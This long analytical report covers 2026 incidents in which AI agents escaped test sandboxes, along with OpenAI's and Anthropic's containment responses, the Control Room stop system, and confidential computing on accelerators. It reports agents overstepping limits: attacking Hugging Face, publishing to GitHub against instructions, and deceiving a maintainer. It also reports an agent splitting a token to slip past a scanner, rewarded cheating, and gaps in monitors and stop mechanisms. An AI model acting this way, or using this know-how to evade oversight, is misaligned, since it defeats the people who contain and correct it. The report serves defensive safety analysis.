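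| | Barrier overcome | Barrier never there | Access granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI tests with Irregular | UK AISI |
| What the testers expected | No internet access | No internet access (Anthropic) | Internet access, used only for the task |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | AISI's security team |
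| Time until the tester noticed | 8 days after the break-in began | About three months for Anthropic's earliest case | Up to three days |
| Most useful remedy | Independent barriers and live monitoring | A connection check before each test | A short list of permitted destinations and live monitoring |

An open connection is the easiest of these failures to prevent. A developer can automatically check every route out of an environment and refuse to start the run if one is open. The check also has to cover contractors, which many security rules could miss. A company could air-gap its own data centre, as the SL5 draft requires, and still send its newest model to an outside firm whose test machines are online.

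A barrier that models can overcome is harder to deal with, because it may pass every test beforehand. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox. Developers can realistically aim to ensure that a model can't escape through a single unknown flaw, and that somebody notices if it tries. They should still expect failures, because even after OpenAI strengthened its isolation following July, a research model gained limited internet access in September.

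Testers who choose to grant internet access can weigh that decision. Irregular argues that tests without the internet are less realistic, since real attackers use it, and that developers may then underestimate a dangerous model and release it. This is a real drawback, but an agent that needs a few tools from known sites does not need to be able to write to everyone on the internet. AISI has decided to make its testers actively justify internet access, and it plans finer controls over what agents can reach.

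### Engineering lapses or misaligned models?

Several companies regard their cases mainly as engineering lapses. Anthropic calls its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Google also denied that Gemini had acted against its training. Irregular sees nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website in its scenario was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken in. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that the Hugging Face incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

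OpenAI's own findings give the engineering view considerable support. When it reran the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The tasks were also badly chosen. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the testers had removed those tasks, or rewarded agents for reporting that they were stuck, the agents would have had much less reason to look for a way out.

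Training had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and sometimes earned rewards for it. A model that has learned to cheat takes the habit into its next test, even if developers have repaired the sandbox. The rewarded cheating could also be called an engineering lapse, since people built the practice tasks and the scoring.

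The agents' written reasoning is better evidence for OpenAI's view. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but still inclined towards its goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated a fellow agent's go-ahead as permission. Others in the same environment called the activity unethical and refused to take part, so the test conditions did not force every agent to attack, although they clearly made an attack more likely.

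Anthropic's view is convincing up to the point where Claude had reason to think its targets were real. Until then, it was following its instructions in what it had been told was a simulation. However, Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and it did not stop for that reason in any of them. That incident also caused the most serious damage. Irregular's point about weak security explains how the model gained access, but it doesn't explain why the model continued.

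The other two Claude models are harder to judge. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic accepts that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour. The internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this because the model was the newest of the three, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

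The AISI case fits the engineering explanation least well. Open internet access made it possible for the agent to deceive a maintainer, but nobody had asked it to. Some prompts misled agents into thinking the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", suggesting a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and an agent that thought it was in a game would be more confused than deceitful.

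Each company's explanation also suits its interests to some degree. A developer that blames a setting can promise a quick fix, while one that blames alignment can say the whole field shares the problem. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the Hugging Face attack implied. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

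On balance, OpenAI's view better explains its own incident and AISI's, while most of what went wrong in Irregular's tests was ordinary carelessness. Security requirements can more easily start with the engineering failures, because an inspector can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether a monitor is running and who has the authority to stop a run. The requirements also have to assume that a model will look for a way out of its test environment, since no inspector can yet certify that it won't.

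## OpenAI's separation of research, internal use and release

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. This was the long-horizon model whose internal use the company paused. On 20 July, the day before its first public statement on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described what had gone wrong.

One of OpenAI's two main examples comes from an internal evaluation in which the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have blocked this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in it, found one and published its entry.

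OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The company lost little because this was a trick for a contest, but a valuable training method could leak in the same way, and OpenAI couldn't make it secret again once competitors had read it.

In the other example, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that scored them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it spotted an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token and disguised the pieces, and told the user it was doing so to get around the scanner. A control that checks each action separately can approve every step of such a plan, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

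OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement is open to question. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees, which a security team would investigate if a person did it.

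The new monitor also leaves the final decision to the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm seems false. This is practical, but the user has the most interest in finishing the task and so may dismiss a real alarm.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that internal use must therefore start small, be monitored and include a way to stop it. OpenAI had restored limited access some weeks before the July post and had seen no serious circumvention since.

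### What each stage allows

The scheme OpenAI published on 18 November treats internal use as a separate stage between research and release. It relies on four protections: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. If one fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone in time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese summary, describes how the balance between these protections shifts as a model moves from one stage to the next.

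| | Research | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Training, testing and research inside isolated systems | Staff's everyday work | Individuals and organisations outside the company |
| What the model can reach | Its sandbox and approved internal services, with no live internet | The internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure | A much wider range of users, tasks and environments |
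| Main protections | Isolation and monitoring | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Alignment, classifiers and investigations after the fact |
| Checks before entry | Safety documentation for the training run | Tests of alignment and of how easily the model can be monitored | More safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

The largest change comes when a model moves from research to internal use. During research, OpenAI assumes the model may misbehave and tries to keep it where it can do little harm. In internal use, the model works on the systems that run the company, and OpenAI depends much more on it behaving well.

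OpenAI runs two kinds of test before that step. One kind checks for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. The other replays recorded sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model would have acted in real work. OpenAI also measures how easily people or other models can monitor the new model. A model is easier to monitor if, for example, it writes down its intention to cheat.

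Once staff are using the model, OpenAI applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Staff who use Codex generally have to turn on Auto-Review, which checks risky actions and refers them back to the user. OpenAI also monitors all use of frontier models at this stage, especially for confidential data being sent where it should not go. These safeguards are a clear improvement on the July tests, which ran without classifiers or monitors.

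Before release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal use again, so internal use also provides evidence for the release stage. After release, it can investigate groups of accounts for patterns that no single conversation would reveal, such as an organised attempt to copy the model by distillation.

The safety review before each step covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

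OpenAI has stopped at least one model at the release stage. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because, in internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel the release. A model that customers would love but that takes risks inside the company would be a harder test of the review.

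### The August measures

OpenAI built much of the research stage in August, after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, then restored a narrower way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume.

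The rebuilt environments isolate untrusted code more strongly and restrict network traffic more tightly. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, as the package service was in July.

The company also reduced standing privileges, meaning access that an account holds even when its owner does not need it. An agent that steals the credentials of an account with standing access to a storage system can get in at any time. If the account has to request access for each job, the agent must either wait or make a request that somebody may notice.

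OpenAI extended its monitoring to more activity involving tools. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and what led up to them. The classifiers are useful because a model's written reasoning is not fully reliable. OpenAI's research in 2025 found that a model that knows it is being monitored can learn to hide its intentions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. Internal activity is probably harder to disguise, although nobody has shown that a model cannot learn to do it.

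OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so misbehaviour could last about an hour. That is a great improvement on July, but the long-horizon model took only an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox.

The 30-minute rules cover all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the rules to all uses of Astra with tools. Basing the rules on capability is sensible because they then also cover research models that OpenAI does not plan to release, like the one that did most of the damage in July.

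With a fixed supply of chips, the extra 20% of inference compute for monitoring would cut the model output available for research by about a sixth (1 − 1/1.2). The delays may have set research back more. OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting for secure environments, and the largest planned RL run was on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, which let the company test its safeguards before relying on them in a large run.

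OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. This was a good choice, because a long pause could otherwise delay the research needed to end the pause.

### 20 September as a test of the new rules

The new measures were tested a month later, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

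Detection worked well. The alert came in half the time OpenAI allowed, and the review began almost immediately. In June, by contrast, on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue.

The run was stopped too late. An agent's contact with an outside service surely counts as a likely breach of a critical boundary. If OpenAI classified it that way, the run continued for about two hours longer than the company's own rule allowed. An agent with worse intentions or better access could have done a lot of damage in that time.

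Isolation had also failed, so OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated. It then added blocks at two independent layers, so that a single mistake should no longer let a model out. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes this as the company's second pause in three months.

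The incident supports OpenAI's decision to combine isolation with monitoring. With isolation alone, the agent might have stayed online until an outsider complained, as happened in July. The incident also suggests that OpenAI had invested more in detecting problems than in stopping them.

### Why training has no live internet access

When training resumed on 1 October, the models no longer had internet access. OpenAI now considers offline training the responsible way to develop frontier models because it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

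OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling research more strictly than later use. Models in research have not finished the safety training and reviews that come before release. Researchers sometimes use them in unusually large groups, such as the 10,000 agents it put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. And a training run involves far more actions than people can check one by one.

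Developers use reinforcement learning to change how a model behaves, so a model that was safe early in a training run may develop unsafe behavior later in it. A safety test from early in the run is therefore weak evidence of how the final model will behave.

OpenAI now separates training from the internet with three layers. A sandbox limits what the model can do, a virtual machine separates the sandbox from the computer beneath it, and network and cloud boundaries cut off the whole cluster. The company tests these layers by having several of its strongest models try to reach the internet together.

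Monitoring is also easier when models train offline, because any successful connection is cause for an alarm and the monitor doesn't have to identify improper visits among thousands of websites. OpenAI's monitors now call security staff and automatically stop the work when they detect a connection. This would have removed most of the 2.5-hour delay in September.

The main drawback is less realistic training. A stored copy of the web lets a model practise finding information, but not dealing with a site that changes or responds to what it does. The model may then first get access to the live internet during internal deployment, at the same time as the company's own systems. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a major change in risk. OpenAI could make the change smaller by granting these kinds of access one at a time, starting with whichever would do the least harm if misused.

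### What a training safety case would require

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed guidelines for what the safety case for a frontier RL run should contain. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which cover alignment, containment and monitoring.

For alignment, the developer would have to avoid rewarding reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Agents and people would check the training data for tasks with such flaws, and scoring programs would penalise models for exploiting them. OpenAI has good reason to start with this, because its July models were sometimes rewarded for cheating during training.

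The developer would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which the run must stop. Otherwise, a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass the review before internal use and misbehave afterwards.

Automated scoring programs would not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning could reveal cheating, but if the scoring program penalizes a model for writing "I will cheat", the model may learn to leave the sentence out and cheat anyway. Keeping the reasoning out of the score makes it more likely to remain useful to the monitors.

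To test containment, developers would repeatedly use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes, after analysing whether this is safe. They would also test every service the model can touch during training, including the stored copy of the web. The attackers have to improve along with the model, because a sandbox that withstood an earlier model may not withstand a newer checkpoint.

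The developer would need a live monitoring system that misses as little misbehaviour as possible, and a priority alert that calls someone and automatically pauses the run. It would also keep the agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later, so that an agent could not delete evidence of its actions and an employee could not damage that evidence by accident.

If a developer followed all of these guidelines, its training would be considerably safer than in July. But the guidelines cover only RL training, so they would not apply to a case like the long-horizon model, which misbehaved mainly in internal use. They also consist mostly of practices to adopt, while a safety case should argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could attack its sandbox every week, keep finding holes and still claim to have followed the practice. To be useful as a condition for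 training, the safety case needs to specify a result that would stop the run, such as the latest checkpoint escaping within a set number of attempts.

### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every research workload in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. It changes how jobs are stopped, because the decision on whether a model may run is no longer made inside the researcher's program.

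*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room authorises and stops jobs that use a model. When a researcher starts a job, the job's program requests a unique ID from Control Room. If a model acts as an agent in the job, the job must be linked to an approved safety case. With each request for model output, the program sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether Control Room still authorises the job. To stop a job, a monitor sends Control Room a termination request with the job's ID, and the engine rejects the job's next requests.

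OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers write many different programs and change them often. A stop button in each program would work only if every author remembered to include it and nobody broke it later. There are far fewer versions of the inference engine, so the company can verify that the stop button works in all of them.

If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines deny requests until it returns. According to The Insider, this rule already applied to frontier research when OpenAI announced the system, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but allowing requests during an outage would be worse, because an agent could then avoid being stopped by disabling Control Room.

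Model output stops at most 35 seconds after the instruction. The delay comes from a cache that briefly stores recent authorisations so that the engines do not overwhelm the service with requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. At 50 tokens a second, one agent could write 1,750 more tokens in 35 seconds, and a group of 10,000 could write 17.5 million. This is a minor risk with a single agent, but it could still matter with a large group in the middle of an attack.

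Control Room can prevent a long delay between the decision to stop a run and the stop itself, but it cannot make people decide faster. The September timings don't show how much of the 2.5 hours was spent deciding. Letting monitors send the stop request themselves may help more. OpenAI would then have to accept that a false alarm will sometimes halt an expensive run, or raise the threshold for alarms and miss more real problems.

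The system also has limits that faster stopping will not remove. It prevents a model from producing more output, but a program that the model has already started would presumably continue until something else ended it. A stolen copy of the weights would run on someone else's inference engine, which does not require OpenAI's authorization. A job can also avoid the check by running a model in some other way, and OpenAI continually searches for such jobs.

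### Where the stages run together

The work done in different stages overlaps, even though the scheme separates the stages clearly on paper. A model learns to be useful by practising on tasks that resemble real ones, so its training environment needs terminals, software packages, search and sometimes other agents. More realistic tasks need more of these tools and services, and each may give the model a way out of the environment. The agent that got online in September was working on a search task.

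Tests, by contrast, never resemble real use closely enough, as the long-horizon model showed, so some failures will appear only when staff begin to use a model. Internal deployment is therefore partly a test, carried out on the company's own systems with real consequences. The November scheme would be stronger if it specified how many people may use a new model at first and how long to wait before giving everyone access.

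OpenAI is also under great pressure to move models into internal use quickly, because every week that a better model stays in research slows the company's most productive work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. In June, agents were still doing less work than people.

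Another weakness is that the separation applies to one model at a time. An older model in internal deployment may write its successor's sandbox, launch the training run or fix the network settings. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A careless or untrustworthy internal model could leave a gap in its successor's isolation, and rules about the successor's access would not prevent this. OpenAI could reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve any change that a model makes to isolation, monitoring or Control Room.

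The other concern is that the research stage relies on monitoring, which may get harder. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable. *ChatGPT Turns 4*, in The Free Press Journal, describes a 30 November essay in which OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the models. This is the right test for a scheme that depends so heavily on monitoring, but OpenAI leaves open who would enforce it.

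### Who can check

Nearly all the evidence for these measures comes from OpenAI, which reported the timings of 20 September, the cost of monitoring, the results of the replayed sessions and the speed of Control Room. Some of what it reported, such as the 2.5 hours, is unflattering, which makes its account more believable.

Outside researchers have begun to examine the measures. Under agreements that OpenAI announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. These projects are useful for both the research and internal stages. However, none of the tasks ITPro lists involves trying to break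 out of the research network, even though isolation is the measure that has failed most conspicuously.

The assessors have less access than Altman promised in September, when he said it would be like an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to others, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

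Zvi quotes Apollo's terms for publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms should prevent OpenAI from completely hiding a bad result, though readers may have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence.

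Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of its scope. The article discloses a conflict of interest, since Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI. It also notes that the researchers who investigated the July break-in had only six days on site. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, which gives them far more time to find out whether the rules work on an ordinary day.

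### Anthropic's pauses

That summer, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI chose what to pause mainly by model, pausing training on its latest models for release, while Anthropic chose more by activity. That suited Anthropic's incidents, which had happened in a contractor's test environment. Pausing by activity also disrupts less work, because safer training can continue, but the company has to know which environments are dangerous. OpenAI's September incident began in an ordinary search task, which a company might well have judged safe.

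OpenAI paused twice in 2026, each time after a breach, while Anthropic later delayed pretraining without first having an incident. Stopping before a breach is better, if only because the company can choose when to stop and can do the work without also handling an emergency.

The two companies also have different safeguards before internal use. OpenAI requires tests and a review, which could be quick if the results are good. Anthropic requires a 14-day waiting period, which is easier for an outsider to verify and harder for an impatient manager to shorten. But the long-horizon model's failures appeared only when people used it, so two weeks without use would not have revealed them. A fixed period of limited, monitored use, followed by OpenAI's review, would give a company both time and evidence of how the model behaves in use.

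## Confidential computing on AI accelerators

Confidential computing protects a model from the people and software that run the machine it is on, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic designed most of their 2026 measures to contain models.

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but an accelerator has to decrypt them to calculate with them. On a normal server, anyone who controls the operating system can read them at that point. Confidential computing tries to prevent this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's owner and software should be unable to read or alter. If a developer rents its accelerators, the TEE should keep out the cloud company's staff and anyone who has hacked that company. In the developer's own data centre, it should keep out the developer's administrators.

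According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its accelerators with the Hopper generation and kept it for Blackwell. The newest generation is Rubin. NVIDIA says the main Rubin product, a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs, is in full production.

### How a protected job starts

A developer that wants to run an unreleased model on rented Blackwell servers can upload only encrypted weights and keep the decryption key on its own server. Before it releases the key, it needs to know that the rented machine is genuine and runs the right software.

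The first step is device identity. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each accelerator. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. The accelerator signs statements about itself with this key, and others can check that the signature comes from a real NVIDIA chip.

When the machine boots, the accelerator runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and its hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. The accelerator also records measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings. Meanwhile, the CPU starts a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the host never holds. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Hopper and Blackwell need a CPU with such a feature because the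 software that controls the accelerator runs inside the virtual machine. But the host creates the virtual machine, so nobody should trust that machine before checking what is in it, as *PAL*M* (2026) points out.

In this check, called attestation, the CPU signs a report on the virtual machine and the accelerator signs one on itself. NVIDIA's attestation service compares both with a list of known good measurements. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, combines the CPU and accelerator evidence in one report.

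If everything matches, the developer's server sends the decryption key into the virtual machine. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. That is convenient for a short job, but two months into a training run, the developer would be relying on a two-month-old check unless it had repeated the attestation.

The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights, but it must move them to the accelerator over PCIe, a connection an attacker could tap. It therefore encrypts them again with a key shared only with the accelerator and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can read. The accelerator fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it internally. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also lets the accelerator detect changes made to the data in transit.

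The accelerator then computes on the plaintext. Accounts differ on whether its memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that it is, while *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the memory as trusted because it sits inside the chip's sealed package. The accelerator returns the output to the virtual machine through another encrypted transfer, and the virtual machine encrypts it again for the intended recipient.

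Each step depends on something that the developer cannot fully check.

| Step | What the developer has to trust | What could happen if that trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | NVIDIA's handling of the fused keys | A fake accelerator passes as genuine |
| Boot | Firmware from NVIDIA and the CPU maker, and the keys that sign it | Flawed or malicious firmware runs with a valid signature |
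| Attestation | The CPU's TEE and signing key, and NVIDIA's checking service | An unprotected machine passes the check |
| Key release | The developer's own key server and its rules | The key goes to the wrong machine |
| Transfer to the accelerator | The encryption software in the virtual machine | The host reads or alters the weights |
| Computation | The accelerator's hardware and the developer's own program | The plaintext weights leak |
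| Output | The virtual machine and the recipient | Someone else reads the results |

NVIDIA appears in most of these rows because it makes the chip, signs the firmware and runs the service that checks the result. An attacker inside NVIDIA could therefore defeat several steps at once. A company worried about SL5 attackers, who may tamper with suppliers, should not count these steps as independent layers of defence.

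Attestation shows only which software started, so a program with a serious flaw still produces a valid measurement.

### What protection costs when running a model

The best recent measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who ran the same workloads with and without confidential computing on one server with eight Blackwell B200 accelerators and an Intel CPU. They work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but probably not neutral about the technology. They measured only speed, not resistance to attack, and excluded the time for attestation and startup.

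| Workload | Accelerators | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answering requests, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B answering requests, adapted software | 1 B200 | Under 1% in the main test |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), long answers | 4 B200 | About 1.5% |
| The same model, long answers | 8 B200 | About 3% |
| The same model, short answers | 8 B200 | About 14% |
| Training a model with 41 billion parameters | 8 B200 | 13% |
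| The same training with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 24% |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters | 8 B200 | 11% |

The slowdown is the loss in output per second when a model answers requests, and the extra time per step during training. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The large difference between the first two rows comes mainly from software. To write one token, the CPU may send the accelerator nearly 200 separate instructions, and confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each because it encrypts the command channel. In a synthetic test, this made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program sent the instructions in a bundle, the step took only 4% longer.

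Standard software also makes the accelerator wait while each new token travels back to the CPU through the bounce buffer. Moving this work to a background process removes most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid found that this change was not yet standard in common inference programs, so a company that turns on confidential mode without making it may lose a third of its capacity and wrongly blame the hardware.

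NVIDIA reports similar results for a 397-billion-parameter model on its newer B300 accelerators, with throughput 1.0–7.5% lower than normal. Its headline figure of 98% of normal performance is near the better end of that range.

Confidential computing reduces throughput much more when models often move in and out of the accelerator. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on one Hopper H100 and found that throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode. This fits *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which found little overhead in the accelerator itself and traced the bottleneck to transfers between CPU and accelerator.

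For a developer that keeps one large model loaded and serves it all day, the overhead is therefore small, at about 3%. An overhead that low is a weak reason not to use confidential computing for internal deployment, where the same weights may serve thousands of staff requests.

### Why training is harder to protect

Running a trained model may take only a few accelerators in one server, but training a frontier model takes thousands, which have to exchange results continually. If those exchanges were unencrypted, an attacker who tapped the links could collect weight updates or alter them to sabotage the training run.

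In one common training method, each accelerator holds a copy of the model and works on different data. The accelerators then average the changes they calculated. To do this, they form a ring, and each passes pieces of its results to its neighbour until all have the combined result. With *n* accelerators, this takes 2(*n* − 1) steps. At every step, each accelerator must encrypt and authenticate what it sends, then decrypt and check what it receives.

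Lee and colleagues count this as 4(*n* − 1) operations per exchange among *n* accelerators, or 12 with four accelerators and 28 with eight. Larger models also need more exchanges. The largest model they tested, a version of GPT-2, needed 142 exchanges in each round of training, or 1,704 operations on four accelerators.

Lee and colleagues found that protection made training on four accelerators 8.7 times slower on average, and almost 42 times slower for that version of GPT-2. These figures are far above the 11–13% in most of the B200 training tests, and they should not be taken as estimates for current hardware. NVIDIA had not yet released the software for protected training on several accelerators, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own programs. Their GPT-2 tests also gave each accelerator only one example at a time, which left little computation to overlap with the delays.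 When they sent fewer, larger messages, the slowdown for GPT-2 on four accelerators fell to about threefold.

On Blackwell, NVIDIA encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between accelerators, for up to eight of them. For Hopper servers with eight accelerators, NVIDIA offers a separate mode called Protected PCIe. Asad and Grunseid report that encrypting NVLink reduces the speed of group exchanges by about 10%, although the bandwidths they list imply 13–16%. Very small messages took about four times as long. Protected training on one server is therefore practical, though slower. A 13% slowdown would add about 12 days to a 90-day run.

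Confidential mode causes a larger problem when accelerators in different servers exchange data. Normally, a network card can read an accelerator's memory directly. Confidential mode on this hardware blocks that, so data has to go from the accelerator to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and from there to the next accelerator. Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted connection between CPU and accelerator at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second, depending on the test, compared with about 52 without protection. Neither they nor Lee and colleagues measured training across several servers, so the 13% figure can't be assumed to hold for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators.

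A standard called TDISP should make the bounce buffer unnecessary by letting a confidential virtual machine accept an accelerator or network card as part of its protected area, with encryption built into the connection. The CPU and the accelerator both have to support TDISP, and any switch between them has to carry the encrypted traffic. In June 2026, Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing services, was still waiting for software such as the Linux kernel to support it.

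Rubin extends protection from a server to a rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that Rubin encrypts every connection among the rack's CPUs and accelerators. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also advertises a version called Confidential Bare Metal to frontier developers that want to spread their work across many data centres. The designs are promising, but so far these are NVIDIA's claims about its own products. A run with 10,000 accelerators would need 139 such racks, and the links between racks would still need protection.

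Confidential mode also complicates training. Engineers use profiling tools to find the slow parts of a run, and confidential mode disables the most detailed ones because their readings could leak secrets. Each time researchers change the measured software, its fingerprint also changes, and someone has to approve the new fingerprint before the key server will accept it.

Reinforcement learning falls between the two cases. The model spends much of the run producing output, and protecting this work adds about as much overhead as protecting ordinary inference. However, the developer also has to keep copying new weights to the accelerators that produce the output. For a 1-terabyte model spread over eight accelerators, each copy would take 12 to 36 seconds at the protected speeds above, instead of about 2.5 seconds. This delay would hardly matter if the weights were copied once an hour, but it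 would be serious if they were copied every minute.

Developers could reasonably start by using confidential computing for internal deployment and for the part of reinforcement learning where the model generates outputs, since it adds little overhead there today. For pretraining, they may have to rely mainly on guarded buildings and strict access rules until they can protect the connections between servers without slowing them too much.

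### The 2025 attacks on CPU protection

Because Blackwell depends on the CPU's TEE, a flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can undermine protection for an NVIDIA accelerator. In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that used a small device fitted between a server's memory and its motherboard.

WireTap, an attack published on 30 September, affected SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the attackers needed less than $1,000 of hardware and 45 minutes to obtain a key that let them forge attestations. Another attack, Battering RAM, extracted secrets from protected memory. SecurityWeek reports that both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

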